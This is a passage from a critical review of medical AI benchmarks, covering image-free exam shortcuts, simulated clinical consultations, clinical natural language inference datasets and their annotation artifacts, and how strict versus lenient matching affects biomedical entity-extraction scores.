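The team first removed the images. On questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), GPT-5 fell from 80.9% to 67.6%. On questions from *JAMA*, another medical journal, it fell only from 86.6% to 82.9%. The written case may contain enough to make the diagnosis, so a small drop is not necessarily a fault in the model. But a high score on the *JAMA* questions is poor evidence that a model can read a scan.

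For a stricter test, the team chose 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the picture, many of them little more than "What is the diagnosis?" Guessing would score 20%. GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the image. Without it, GPT-5 scored 37.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 scored about the same. GPT-4o scored lowest, at 3.4%, because it usually refused to answer, as a careful doctor would, and accuracy counts a refusal as an error.

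To find the source of the extra 18 points or so, the team replaced the wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions. With all four replaced and no image, GPT-5's score fell to 20%, the score expected from guessing. So the models had been getting their information from the original set of options. One plausible explanation is that exam writers choose wrong answers that resemble the right one, so the right answer may be the one with most in common with the others. Another is that the model had seen the question in training and recognised it by its options, which are almost the only distinctive text when the question is "What is the diagnosis?" The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. With the image present, the same replacement raised GPT-5's score from 66.3% to 90.9%, because the irrelevant options were easy to rule out.

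The evidence on option order is weaker than the paper suggests. Without the image, GPT-5 answered 10 fewer of the 175 questions correctly when the options were shuffled, which Gu, Fu and colleagues attribute to a reliance on familiar positions. With the image, it answered 8 more correctly after shuffling, which they attribute mainly to chance. The two changes are nearly the same size, so chance could also explain the drop. The other models also scored lower after shuffling without the image, so the effect may be real, but it appears only when the model lacks the information it needs.

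In another test, the team replaced the image in each of 40 questions with one that matched a wrong option, making that option the right answer. GPT-5's score fell from 83.3% to 51.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. The models may have repeated a memorized answer instead of using the new image. But the new images may also have been harder to read, as the team acknowledges, and a fair comparison would need clinicians to answer both versions.

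Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, apply the same idea to MedQA. They put the original questions to 16 models, then attack only those that each model answered correctly. This tests whether a correct answer is stable. But some correct answers will have been lucky and would change on a second attempt anyway, so the right comparison is with a rerun of the unaltered questions.

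### Exam scores and clinical tasks

A model could use shortcuts on exams and still be good at clinical work. Kim and Yoon (2025), in *Questioning Our Questions*, checked whether models that do better on exams also do better on clinical tasks. They collected 702 results for 85 models from 168 published studies of clinical tasks, and compared the models' ranking on each task with the same models' ranking on exam benchmarks.

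MedQA was the best predictor, with an average rank correlation of 0.588, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. Its average Kendall's tau was 0.520, which means that, leaving ties aside, the one of two models with the higher MedQA score also did better on the clinical task about 76% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Exam scores seem to predict clinical results largely because better models tend to be better at everything. GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, had a correlation of 0.540 with clinical results, almost the same as MedMCQA's 0.539 and higher than PubMedQA's 0.390. Exam scores are therefore useful for telling a weak model from a strong one, but they are little help in choosing between two strong models for a particular job.

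About 66% of the clinical results came from multiple-choice tests and 16% used board-exam questions, so the correlation is partly between one exam and another, which probably makes the link look stronger than it is. MedQA scores predicted results well for diagnosis, treatment and medical knowledge, but much less well for communicating with patients, managing their care overall and extracting information from records. Each task compared only 3.6 models on average, and Kim and Yoon estimated 42% of the medical benchmark scores because nobody had published them, so their 0.588 is a rough figure for models released before 2025.

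Ren, Fan and colleagues (2026) avoid some of these problems in *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* by building a test from hospital data. They also found that models were much less accurate on real clinical decisions than on exams.

### The right diagnosis after an incomplete consultation

Exam questions supply the relevant facts, which doctors have to find for themselves in practice. *KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how well models do this, using 333 simulated consultations written by clinicians. A language model plays the patient from a script. The model under test has 32 turns to ask questions, order tests and record a diagnosis. It can't see the scoring key, which lists the accepted diagnoses, the topics it must ask about and the actions it must take. The typical case has four required topics and five required actions.

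A consultation counts as fully correct only if it passes four checks:

s = D × W × A × H

D is 1 if the diagnosis is right, W is 1 if the model took every required action, A is 1 if it kept to limits on how to carry out those actions, and H is 1 if it asked about every required topic. Each is otherwise 0, so one failure makes the whole score 0. These are the results for five of the 31 models, in per cent:

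| Model | Right diagnosis | All required actions | Required topics covered | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.7 | 44.1 | 89.9 | 29.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.2 | 27.9 | 85.5 | 16.8 |
| GPT-6-astra | 87.4 | 39.3 | 88.0 | 24.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.2 | 53.2 | 73.5 | 23.4 |
| GPT-5.3-codex | 84.4 | 8.7 | not listed here | 3.6 |

Claude Opus 5 had the highest rate of fully correct consultations, 29.4%, although it got the diagnosis right in 90.7% of cases. Claude Opus 4.8 scored well above GPT-5.4 on diagnosis, but GPT-5.4 got more consultations fully correct.

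Most of the gap comes from missed actions, since Opus 5 took all the required actions in only 44.1% of cases. The topics column is an average, so it overstates how often the model covered every topic. A model that covers each topic 90% of the time will cover all four in only about 66% of cases. Multiplying 0.907, 0.441 and 0.66 gives 0.26, close to the actual result of 29.4%. The result is therefore low because many consultations had one or two omissions, even if few of them were badly wrong.

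It is hard to judge how serious those omissions are, because Fang and colleagues don't report how often doctors would pass the same checks, and two good doctors might order different tests for the same patient. Removing the limit on turns made little difference. Opus 5 passed 38% of a 50-case sample without the limit and 34% with it, a difference of two cases. The checks can also pass a poor consultation. Qwen3-4B, a small model, passed one case after producing garbled sentences.

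The tool requirement mainly penalises doing too little. A model could often pass it by ordering every available test, unless the case specifically ruled that out. In *How to benchmark medical AI agents*, Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues (2026) argue that benchmarks should also measure how safely a model works through a case and how sensibly it uses resources.

An exam-style score based on a written case doesn't show how well a model diagnoses when it has to question the patient itself. KlinikeBench tested some models both ways. DeepSeek-v4-flash got 64.2% of diagnoses right when it received the patient's symptoms and history all at once, but only 18.0% when it had to ask for them. GPT-5.4 scored 12.9 points higher in conversation, perhaps because it could order tests.

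### What exam questions are still good for

Exam questions remain popular partly because they are cheap to run. Warner and colleagues estimated that GLM 4.7, the most expensive of the models they hosted themselves, cost less than a cent per question. At that rate, the whole MedQA test would cost under 10 dollars. Anyone can rerun it, and the answer key doesn't change with a human grader's judgment or a new version of a grading model. By contrast, KlinikeBench needed more than 35 clinicians to write and evaluate its cases, and its scores depend on a language model, GPT-5.4-mini, which plays the patient and also checks whether the required topics came up. When the team put other models in either role, the overall ranking stayed similar, but the top-ranked model sometimes changed.

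Easy questions are also better than hard ones for spotting weak models. On the easy part of MedConceptsQA, a test of medical codes, the large models in Medmarks averaged 0.945 and the smallest 0.414. On MedXpertQA, a harder test, the gap was smaller, with scores of about 0.29 and 0.15. For a hospital that wants to run a small model on its own computers for privacy, a low score on an easy test is a good reason to choose a different model, once someone has checked that formatting didn't cause it.

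*Position: Benchmarks Do Not Measure Deployment Readiness in Clinical AI* (2026) recommends using benchmarks to find candidate models but not to justify using those models on patients. Even when an exam score is used only as a filter, the cut-off should be lenient, because some systems with modest benchmark results have later benefited patients.

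## Natural language inference on patient notes and trial reports

Exam questions test what a model knows about medicine in general. Natural language inference tests whether it can check a statement, called the hypothesis, against a particular text, called the premise. Romanov and Shivade (2018), in *Lessons from Natural Language Inference in the Clinical Domain*, introduced MedNLI, a widely used clinical dataset of this kind. Their instructions to the clinicians who wrote it included three hypotheses for the premise "Patient has type II diabetes":

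| Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|
| "Patient suffers from a chronic condition" | Entailment (it follows) |
| "Patient has hypertension" | Neutral (it may or may not be true) |
| "The patient's insulin levels are normal without any medications" | Contradiction |

The third label is doubtful. People with type 2 diabetes respond poorly to insulin, but many have normal or high levels of it, so the example probably should have mentioned blood sugar.

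A hospital could use the same kind of check on a discharge summary drafted by a model. Suppose the draft says the patient has no drug allergies. If the notes record a reaction to penicillin, they contradict the draft, and a clinician can correct it. If the notes never mention allergies, the right label is neutral, and someone has to ask the patient.

### How clinicians wrote MedNLI

Romanov and Shivade took their premises from the "Past Medical History" sections of notes in MIMIC-III. For each premise, a clinician wrote one sentence that was definitely true of the patient, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. Four clinicians worked through 4,683 premises in six weeks and produced 14,049 pairs, of which 1,422 are used for testing. The usual metric is accuracy, and random guessing would be right about 33% of the time.

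Some pairs mainly test vocabulary. In one, the premise lists raised ALT and AST, which the model has to recognise as abnormal liver tests. Other pairs require judgment. The premise "She was not able to speak, but appeared to comprehend well" is labelled as entailing that the patient had aphasia, a language disorder usually caused by brain damage, although a breathing tube could also have stopped her from speaking. Entailment in MedNLI therefore means what a clinician would reasonably conclude, which is a looser standard than strict logic.

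In a pilot, two radiologists labelled each other's pairs, 552 in all. Their kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, was 0.78. With three equally common labels, that means they agreed on about 85% of pairs. Most of their disagreements were about whether a statement was definitely true or only possibly true. Each pair in the final dataset has one clinician's label, because the team lacked time and money for more.

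The best models now match the labels at least as often as the second radiologist did. *HealMed* (2026), a medical benchmark in nine languages, includes 150 MedNLI pairs, and five commercial models scored 85.3% to 91.3% on the English version. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about 5 points. Gemma 3 27B, a much smaller open model, got one fewer pair right than Claude Opus 4.8.

Model scores still differ widely on translated versions. In Zulu, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 84.7% and Gemma 57.3%, while Qwen2.5 72B fell from 86.7% in English to 32.7%, about the same as guessing. *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026) reports a similar drop for GPT-5-mini, from 88.6% in English to 31.4% in Wolof. These gaps mostly reflect how well the models handle each language, so they don't help an English-speaking hospital choose between models.

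### Guessing the label without the premise

A clinician who has to write thousands of true, possible and false sentences falls into habits. In *MedNLI Is Not Immune*, Herlihy and Rudinger (2021) tested whether a model could use those habits to predict the labels. They trained fastText, a simple word-based text classifier, on the hypotheses without the premises, and it got 62.6% of the test labels right. Romanov and Shivade had found a similar figure, 61.9%, but did not look into the cause.

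Contradictions were the easiest to spot. The classifier found 345 of the 474 in the test set, compared with 290 neutral hypotheses and 255 entailments, also out of 474 each. Herlihy and Rudinger then looked for words that were unusually common under each label, and tested three writing habits that might explain them:

| Label | Typical wording | Suspected habit | Share of matching pairs with this label |
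|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | "normal heart rhythm", "no treatment" | Deny the premise or say that the patient is well | 83.8% |
| Neutral | "smoking", "obesity" | Suggest a plausible cause | 57.8% |
| Entailment | "antibiotics", "comorbidities" | Replace a specific term with a general one | 45.2% |

The first habit is especially revealing because MIMIC-III covers intensive care patients, who are rarely healthy. No single phrase accounts for much of the result. "Normal heart rhythm" appears in only about 0.3% of the contradictions, but "normal" also appears in many other phrases.

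Herlihy and Rudinger also divided MedNLI into easy and difficult pairs. Their filter repeatedly trained 64 simple classifiers and removed the pairs that the classifiers usually got right. On the difficult test pairs, the hypothesis-only classifier scored 40%, barely above the 37% from always choosing the most common label. Some of that drop is inevitable, since the filter removes pairs that simple classifiers get right, but the difficult pairs are still a useful test for other models.

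For a model fine-tuned on MedNLI, the baseline is therefore about 63%, well above the 33% expected from guessing. A prompted model has had less chance to learn the writers' habits, unless its training data included the dataset. Testing it with and without the premises would show how much it relies on them.

### Trial reports and reworded statements

*NLI4CT* (Jullien, Valentino and colleagues, 2023) applies the same task to clinical trial reports. It uses 1,000 breast cancer trial reports from ClinicalTrials.gov, a public US register. Experts wrote 2,400 statements about the trials' entry criteria, treatments, results or side effects, and 40% of them compare two trials. A model must decide whether the report supports or contradicts each statement, with no neutral option. In a second task, it picks out the lines of the report that justify the answer.

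Many statements require arithmetic, such as adding up all the heart problems in one group of patients. Some require medical knowledge, though *Dissecting Clinical Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) counts 223 test statements that depend on recognising equivalent wording and 131 that depend on clinical reasoning.

The experts tried to avoid wording that gives away the answer by writing a true statement first, then altering it to make a false one of similar style and length. BERT, trained on the statements alone, reached 60.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing and 55.0% when it also had the reports. This suggests that some giveaways remain, though the 60.6% is probably a little high because the team reported the version of the model that did best on the test set. Jullien and colleagues argue that the dataset contains few giveaways, because the statement-only model's F1 of 0.626 is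 below the 0.66 from always answering "entailment". But that strategy gets its high F1 from perfect recall and is right only half the time.

Three volunteers who relabelled 100 test statements matched the answer key 85% of the time on average. The best system in a 2023 competition reached an F1 of 0.856, so there may be little room left for improvement on the original statements.

For the next competition, Jullien, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *SemEval-2024 Task 2*, added 5,000 rewritten versions of the 500 test statements. One original statement, which the report supports, says that a treatment lasts 14 days. Its rewrites include:

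| Rewrite | Correct label |
|---|---|
| The treatment lasts 2 weeks | Still entailment |
| The same statement, preceded by an unrelated medical definition | Still entailment |
| The treatment lasts 3 hours | Now contradiction |
| The treatment lasts a year | Now contradiction |

The competition used two metrics for the rewrites:

Consistency = unchanged answers / rewrites that keep the original label

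Faithfulness = changed answers / rewrites that reverse the original label

Faithfulness counts only rewrites of statements that the model originally labelled correctly. Consistency also counts rewrites of statements it labelled incorrectly, so a model can score 1 by repeating the same wrong answer. The two metrics need to be read together because a model that always answers "entailment" scores 1 on consistency but 0 on faithfulness. A model that answers at random scores about 0.5 on both.

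These are the results for five of the 25 systems, with F1 measured on the original statements:

| Team | Model | F1 | Faithfulness | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FZI-WIM | Mixtral 8x7B, fine-tuned | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| NYCU-NLP | SOLAR 10.7B, fine-tuned | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Edinburgh Clinical NLP | GPT-4, prompted | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| YNU-HPCC | DeBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
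| Concordia University | BART, fine-tuned | 0.66 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

GPT-4 and DeBERTa, a smaller BERT-style model, had almost the same F1 scores. But when rewriting a statement reversed its correct label, DeBERTa kept its old answer a third of the time, compared with 5% for GPT-4. For a hospital that wants to catch false statements, this difference matters more than the F1 scores.

GPT-4 did less well on consistency, changing its answer on 22% of the rewrites that should have made no difference. A bias towards "contradiction" can also produce high faithfulness, because the rewrites that reverse a label mostly turn true statements into false ones. A model that tends to answer "contradiction" whenever the wording is unusual will do well on them.

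BART almost never changed its answer when it should have. Such a system would normally be very consistent, but BART's consistency was only 0.39. The organisers may have calculated the scores somewhat differently from the published formulas.

### Knowing a fact and using it

A wrong label doesn't show whether a model lacked a medical fact or failed to apply it. Jullien, Valentino and Freitas (2025), in *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation*, tried to separate the two by pairing each inference item with true-or-false questions about the knowledge it requires.

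In one item, a woman with diabetes and severe kidney disease takes 1,000 mg of metformin twice a day. According to the statement, the treatment should improve her blood sugar, reduce her cardiovascular risk and protect her kidneys. The label in the answer key is "contradiction", because metformin is dangerous for someone whose kidneys work so poorly. The matching true-or-false question is whether this dose is unsafe for her.

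Six models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 0.918 on the knowledge questions but only 0.25 on the inference items. Their lowest average, 0.04, was on items like the metformin one, which combine a drug, a dose and a patient's condition. Jullien and colleagues conclude that the models have the relevant knowledge but lack the structured internal representations needed to use it reliably.

However, 0.25 is below the 0.33 expected from guessing, which suggests that the models may have interpreted the labels differently from how they are used in the answer key. The study defines a contradiction as a statement that can't be true if the premise is true. One premise says that 8 of 20 wounds healed within 14 days of treatment with a cream, with no comparison group, and the statement says that the cream speeds up healing. The premise neither proves this nor rules it out, so by the study's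 definition the label should be "neutral". The template for these items sets the answer to "contradiction", even though Jullien and colleagues praise a model for answering "neutral".

The metformin item has a similar problem, since a drug can lower blood sugar and still be dangerous. "Contradiction" is the correct answer to every item in two of the four groups, and the prompts don't define the labels. When asked the same question repeatedly, the models gave the same answer about 87% of the time. That fits the researchers' view that the models were using faulty shortcuts, but the models may instead have consistently interpreted the labels differently from the researchers.

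One of the less excusable mistakes involves a patient with fever, flank pain, painful urination and a urine culture positive for *E. coli*, whose doctor blames a pulled muscle. In some runs, models rejected the statement that she had a urinary tract infection because the doctor had said otherwise. The study has only 40 items, ten in each group, which is too few to show how common such errors are.

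A follow-up, *Compartmentalised Agentic Reasoning for Clinical NLI* (Jullien, Xu and colleagues, 2025), weakens the claim that the failures are fundamental. It expanded the test to 80 items and gave models a step-by-step procedure for each type of problem. Models had to look for a comparison group when judging claims about cause and effect, and rank a laboratory result above a doctor's opinion when the evidence conflicted. Other steps checked and corrected the answer.

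With instructions, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from about 68% to 98% on cause and effect, and from at most 25% to 80% on conflicting evidence. It reached only 48% on combinations of drug, dose and patient, but DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% on these when the researchers told it which type of problem it faced. The models could evidently do much of this reasoning when instructed. However, the instructions also explained how to assign the labels, including that an unsupported causal claim counts as a contradiction, so some of the improvement may come from learning the labelling rules. Testing a prompt that defined the labels without adding a reasoning procedure would help to separate the two effects.

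### Which suites still include inference

Inference remains common in suites organised by language task. BLUE included MedNLI, and Wu and colleagues kept inference as one of BRIDGE's eight task types. It is also one of three formats in HealMed, which adds BioNLI, a set of pairs from biomedical text. The five commercial models scored 73% to 79% on the English BioNLI pairs, so inference on research text leaves more room for improvement than MedNLI. *Med-CoReasoner* (2026) includes inference in its multilingual tests and scores it by exact match.

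MedHELM groups tasks by clinical job, so it has no category for inference, but some of its tasks need much the same skill. Answering yes, no or uncertain to CLEAR's question about suicidal behaviour is close to deciding whether the note supports a statement, contradicts it or leaves it open. If the question is the same for every note, a model can't guess the answer from the wording alone, as it often can with MedNLI's hypotheses.

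## Information extraction scored by exact match

In information extraction, the model produces a list of findings instead of choosing between two or three labels, as it would in an inference task. It isn't told how many findings to list or where the annotators (the people who marked the reference answers) would begin and end each one. Most benchmarks count a finding as correct only if it matches the reference exactly, so the score depends partly on whether the model follows the same conventions as the annotators.

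### From a sentence to an F1 score

Suppose a hospital note reads "CXR: left lower lobe pneumonia. Hx COPD. Started azithromycin." An annotator marks two problems, "left lower lobe pneumonia" and "COPD" (a chronic lung disease), and one drug, "azithromycin". A model gets COPD and azithromycin right but returns only "pneumonia" for the infection.

Under strict scoring, both the type and the exact stretch of text must match. Two of the model's three findings are correct, and it found two of the three reference entities, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.67. Under lenient (or relaxed) scoring, any overlap with a reference entity of the same type is enough, and F1 is 1.0. The score depends on what the model returns for the infection:

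| Model's answer, labelled as a problem | Strict F1 | Lenient F1 |
|---|---|---|
| "left lower lobe pneumonia" | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "pneumonia" | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| "left lower lobe" | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Nothing | 0.80 | 0.80 |

If the correct answer is "left lower lobe pneumonia", strict scoring gives a model a lower score for extracting "pneumonia" than for extracting nothing. This is because a boundary error counts as both a false finding and a missed entity, while an omission counts only as a missed entity. Lenient scoring is too lax, since it gives full marks for "left lower lobe", which isn't a disease.

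Fine-tuned BERT-type models usually label each word piece as the beginning of an entity, the inside of one, or neither, so every entity has a position in the text. Prompted models tend to return only the words, which a program must then find in the note. If the note contains "COPD" and the model returns "chronic obstructive pulmonary disease", the program finds no match and the correct answer is counted as wrong.

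### The annotators' rules

NCBI-Disease consists of 793 PubMed abstracts in which two people marked the diseases. They agreed 87.5% of the time, according to *DNorm*, a paper on linking disease names to standard codes. BC5CDR has 1,500 abstracts in which chemicals, diseases and the links between them are marked. *A knowledge-poor approach to chemical-disease relation extraction* reports that BC5CDR's annotators agreed on 96.3% of chemicals and 88.8% of diseases in the test set, counting the entities both marked as a share of those either marked. These figures correspond to F1 scores of about 0.98 and 0.94. Automatic systems helped the annotators, which may have raised their agreement.

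Diseases are probably harder to extract than chemicals because their names often come with adjectives. A chemical name is often a single word, but an annotator has to decide whether "severe" or "left-sided" is part of a disease name. Zhao and Goto (2025), in *Can Frontier LLMs Replace Annotators in Biomedical Text Mining?*, note that the annotation instructions are five pages long for NCBI-Disease and eight for BC5CDR. They found that GPT-4 tended to mark fewer words per disease than the BC5CDR annotators did. Many of its errors were reasonable readings that broke a rule in the instructions.

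*A tree-based corpus annotated with Cyber-Syndrome, symptoms, and acupoints* summarises the NCBI-Disease annotation rules, which include a special notation for composite names, where diseases share a word. If the annotators treat "breast and ovarian cancer" as one item, a model that returns "breast cancer" and "ovarian cancer" has identified both diseases, but exact match counts two false positives and one false negative.

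Other datasets have different rules. In *PrionNER*, Dao, Ly and colleagues (2026) marked symptoms, tests, diagnoses and other details in 317 abstracts about prion diseases, a group of rare and fatal brain disorders. Their annotators chose the shortest suitable stretch of text, so by their rule "pneumonia" might have been the right answer in the example above.

Names can also contain other names, as "left lower lobe pneumonia" contains "left lower lobe". Many systems can't represent this, so benchmarks often leave such cases out. Dao and colleagues scored nested, overlapping and broken-up names separately. The best model reached an F1 of 13.7 out of 100 on them, compared with 81.9 on ordinary names. But the test set has only 80 nested pairs and 34 broken-up names among 1,806 entities, so omitting them wouldn't change the overall score much.

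Relation extraction has a different problem, because some pairs are unlabelled. In ChemProt, the model receives a sentence with a chemical and a protein marked, and chooses one of five relations or "false". The original annotators didn't label every pair, so for BLURB's training and development data, Gu and colleagues followed earlier work and marked the remaining pairs in each sentence as false. Some of those pairs may in fact be related, and if the test data has the same kind of error, a model that recognises the relation loses precision. Researchers have also filled in the test set in slightly different ways, so two ChemProt scores may come from different sets of pairs.

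BC5CDR records each chemical–disease relation once per document, so there is no question of which mention to link. *Chemical-induced disease relation extraction via convolutional neural network* reports that the annotators' agreement on these relations is unknown, which makes it hard to say what a very good score would be.

### Fine-tuned models against GPT-4

*Benchmarking large language models for biomedical natural language processing applications and recommendations* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared prompted and fine-tuned models on 12 datasets, two for each of six tasks: entity recognition, relation extraction, document classification, question answering, summarisation and simplification. It tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, LLaMA 2 13B and PMC LLaMA 13B, a version of LLaMA further trained on medical papers and textbooks.

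The team prompted the models with no examples, one example and five examples, and also fine-tuned the two LLaMA models on each dataset. For comparison, they took the best published results from older fine-tuned models. These are the F1 scores on the four extraction datasets, with strict matching for entities and macro-F1 for relations:

| Dataset | What the model looks for | Best older fine-tuned model | GPT-4, no examples | GPT-4, five examples | LLaMA 2, no examples | LLaMA 2, fine-tuned |
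|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC5CDR | Chemicals | 0.950 | 0.799 | 0.798 | 0.394 | 0.915 |
| NCBI-Disease | Diseases | 0.909 | 0.583 | 0.639 | 0.221 | 0.868 |
| ChemProt | Chemical–protein relations | 0.734 | 0.325 | 0.376 | 0.139 | 0.461 |
| DDI2013 | Drug–drug interactions | 0.792 | 0.297 | 0.328 | 0.131 | 0.622 |

The older fine-tuned models scored higher on all four extraction tasks. The gap was widest on drug interactions, where the best prompted model scored 0.33 and the best older model 0.79. On MedQA, however, GPT-4 scored 0.716 without examples, while the best older model scored only 0.420. GPT-4's trouble with disease names is therefore unlikely to come from a lack of medical knowledge.

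The fine-tuned models were trained on thousands of labelled sentences, more than 5,000 for NCBI-Disease, while GPT-4 was given at most five. The comparison is useful for someone who already has that many labelled sentences, but less so for a hospital that has none and would have to pay clinicians to produce them.

Entity boundaries can't explain the gap on relation extraction, because ChemProt and DDI2013 supply the entities. The format of ChemProt's labels may add some difficulty, but it explains little of GPT-4's low score. ChemProt uses codes such as "CPR:9", which stands for "SUBSTRATE". In a few cases GPT-3.5 answered with the name instead of the code, but GPT-4 never did.

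Chen and colleagues also tried to count boundary errors on NCBI-Disease, but their figures are inconsistent. A fine-tuned BioBERT matched 863 of the 960 reference diseases and returned 111 wrong ones, which gives its reported F1 of 0.892. The 269 boundary errors listed separately are too many to be consistent with those counts, so the figures can't show how many of the models' errors were near misses.

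### Newer models

*Benchmarking GPT-5 for biomedical natural language processing* (Hou, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) repeated the tests with GPT-4o and GPT-5, using the same prompts and data. Without examples, GPT-5 scored 0.886 on chemicals, fairly close to the fine-tuned model's 0.950. With five examples, it scored only 0.691 on diseases, compared with 0.909 for the fine-tuned model. On ChemProt, it scored 0.616 with five examples, much better than GPT-4 but still 12 points behind the fine-tuned model.

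On DDI2013, GPT-4o scored 0.787 with five examples, almost the same as the best fine-tuned model and better than GPT-5. GPT-5 did better on all the medical question sets, so its lower score here probably has little to do with its knowledge of pharmacology. Hou and colleagues suggest the results depend heavily on the label scheme and on how closely a model follows the prompt.

By late 2026, the gap between prompted and fine-tuned models on diseases was smaller. In *A Guideline-Augmented Multi-Agent Framework for Schema-as-Code Biomedical Named Entity Recognition*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four prompting methods on NCBI-Disease. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 0.82 with all four, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranged from 0.62 to 0.78. The best prompted score is about 9 points below the best fine-tuned one, compared with 27 points in the study by Chen and colleagues, though the two teams used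 different prompts.

Prompted models now outperform fine-tuned ones in some tests. *Schema-Grounded LLM Extraction for FHIR Patient Digital Twins* (2026) used hospital notes from the 2018 n2c2 challenge, a public competition on finding drugs, their doses and their side effects. A general model given no examples scored 0.80 on entities and 0.70 on relations, compared with 0.78 and 0.69 for the better of two systems trained on the dataset. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Biomedical Relation Extraction* (2026), OpenAI's o1 scored 0.89 with one example, while fine-tuned BERT-type models scored between 0.52 and 0.63. Fine-tuned models do much better on ChemProt and DDI2013, so this dataset may have been unusually hard for them to learn from.

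*Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition* (2026) found the opposite. Two fine-tuned BERT models scored about 0.84 with lenient matching, while two recent large models, Qwen3.6-35B and GPT-OSS-120B, reached only 0.300 and 0.265 without examples. After the team fine-tuned its main group of large models, all eight with at least 13 billion parameters beat both BERT models. A likely reason for the mixed results is that "drug" and "dose" mean much the same to everyone, while a detailed label scheme includes distinctions that a model can't infer.

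### Missed content or unlearned rules?

The difference between strict and lenient scores roughly indicates how much boundaries matter. In *LLM-IE*, Hsu and Roberts (2025) gave Llama 3.1 70B eight examples and tested it on the 2018 n2c2 notes. Its F1 was 0.715 with strict matching and 0.805 with lenient matching. The lenient score equals the average for the 2018 competitors, who could train on the dataset.

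For every 100 reference entities, the model found about 62 exactly and another seven or eight by overlap, and missed 31 altogether. Boundary errors therefore account for about a fifth of the entities it failed to match exactly. The amount of text it received at once mattered more. These results come from prompting it one sentence at a time, but when it processed a whole note, it found only 40 of every 100 entities, even with lenient matching. Many of those omissions must come from handling a long document rather than from failing to recognise a drug.

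Boundaries matter less for other kinds of entity. Strict and lenient F1 were almost identical, at 0.701 and 0.704, when the task was to find names, dates and other details that identify a patient. The notes came from the 2014 i2b2 challenge, an earlier competition in the same series.

Without examples, the open model Gemma 4 31B scored 71.4 on PrionNER and GPT-5.4 scored 64.9. PubMedBERT, fine-tuned on the dataset, scored 81.6, about the same as the annotators' agreement with each other (81.8). By a similar calculation, PubMedBERT returned about 99 entities for every 100 in the reference, of which 81 were right. Gemma returned about 84, of which 66 were right. Each model therefore returned about 18 entities that didn't match, and Gemma's lower score comes almost entirely from returning fewer entities.

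Some of those omissions may still occur because the model hasn't learned the annotators' rules for what to extract, even if it interprets the phrase correctly. Lenient scoring allows for differences in where an entity ends, but not in whether a phrase counts as an entity.

Few-shot results help to separate these explanations. A single example raised LLaMA 2's exact matches on NCBI-Disease from 148 to 449 out of 960. As with the few-shot gains on BRIDGE, the model probably learned mainly what sort of answer to give. Stronger models gain much less. Five examples added nearly 6 points to GPT-4's score on diseases but nothing on chemicals, and GPT-5's score on chemicals fell slightly, from 0.886 to 0.874. Chen and colleagues also tried using the training sentences most similar to each test sentence as examples, but this didn't help on either entity dataset.

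A capable model probably understands the format already, and five example sentences can illustrate only a few of the rules in a five-page guideline. To supply the rules, Li and colleagues had a model work them out from the training data and keep those that led to correct answers. Removing this step lowered the NCBI-Disease score by 3.2 points for Gemini and 2.3 for DeepSeek. The rules evidently help, but a short list of them doesn't eliminate the gap.

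Fine-tuning raises scores much more. It took LLaMA 2, a small model from 2023 that has far less medical knowledge than Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 0.221 to 0.868 on diseases, above Gemini's 0.82. This is the best evidence that most of the remaining gap on NCBI-Disease reflects the annotators' conventions. Some of the gain could also come from memorizing names that appear in both the training and test abstracts. *What Do Biomedical NER and Entity Linking Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) warns that even a carefully annotated dataset can have this kind of overlap.

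Relation extraction is a partial exception. On BC5CDR, Zhao and Goto found that GPT-4 extracted an average of 2.88 relations per abstract, while the reference had 2.16 and a fine-tuned BioBERT extracted 2.27. BioBERT's average was closer to the reference, but it often extracted the wrong relations, and its F1 was 0.44 compared with GPT-4's 0.69. Deciding whether a drug caused a disease takes more understanding than marking the disease's name, so a model that understands the text better can score higher without having learned the annotation conventions.

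After fine-tuning, boundary errors make up a larger share of a model's errors. In *A Unified Biomedical Named Entity Recognition Framework with Large Language Models* (2025), 65.2% of a fine-tuned model's errors on a Chinese medical dataset involved the wrong boundary. About half of those were within two tokens of the correct boundary.

### When a boundary matters

Some of these near misses are harmless. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) tests whether models can link phrases to standard medical concepts. It notes that several annotations can be valid and that exact matching may reward following a convention over capturing the meaning.

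But clinicians care about boundaries too. In *CardioLM* (2026), clinicians working in seven languages rated a system that extracts diseases, symptoms, procedures and medication from heart patients' records. It received an average rating of 73%, compared with 26% for a system based on rules and dictionaries, but the clinicians named imprecise boundaries as one of its main limitations. A shortened name can also lead to the wrong code. In one example from the n2c2 study, a model given "Type 2 diabetes mellitus with neuropathy" assigned the general code for diabetes, losing the type.

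Entities that a system returns but the annotators didn't mark also need checking. Some may be real entities outside the dataset's rules and others mistakes, but F1 counts them all as false positives. The system in *STRUCTSENSE* (Chhetri, Chen and colleagues, 2025) returned between 1,000 and 3,600 such entities on two biomedical datasets. It found at least 90% of the reference entities with lenient matching, but only 62.5% to 85.8% with strict matching. It includes a model already fine-tuned on NCBI-Disease, so its results are weak evidence of what prompting alone can do.

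A breakdown of errors would be more useful to a hospital than either F1 score. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Rare Disease Named Entity Recognition* (2025) sorts results into exact matches, entities with the wrong boundaries, the wrong type or both, spurious entities, and missed entities. A clinician could then review a sample of the mismatches and judge how many would matter for a patient.

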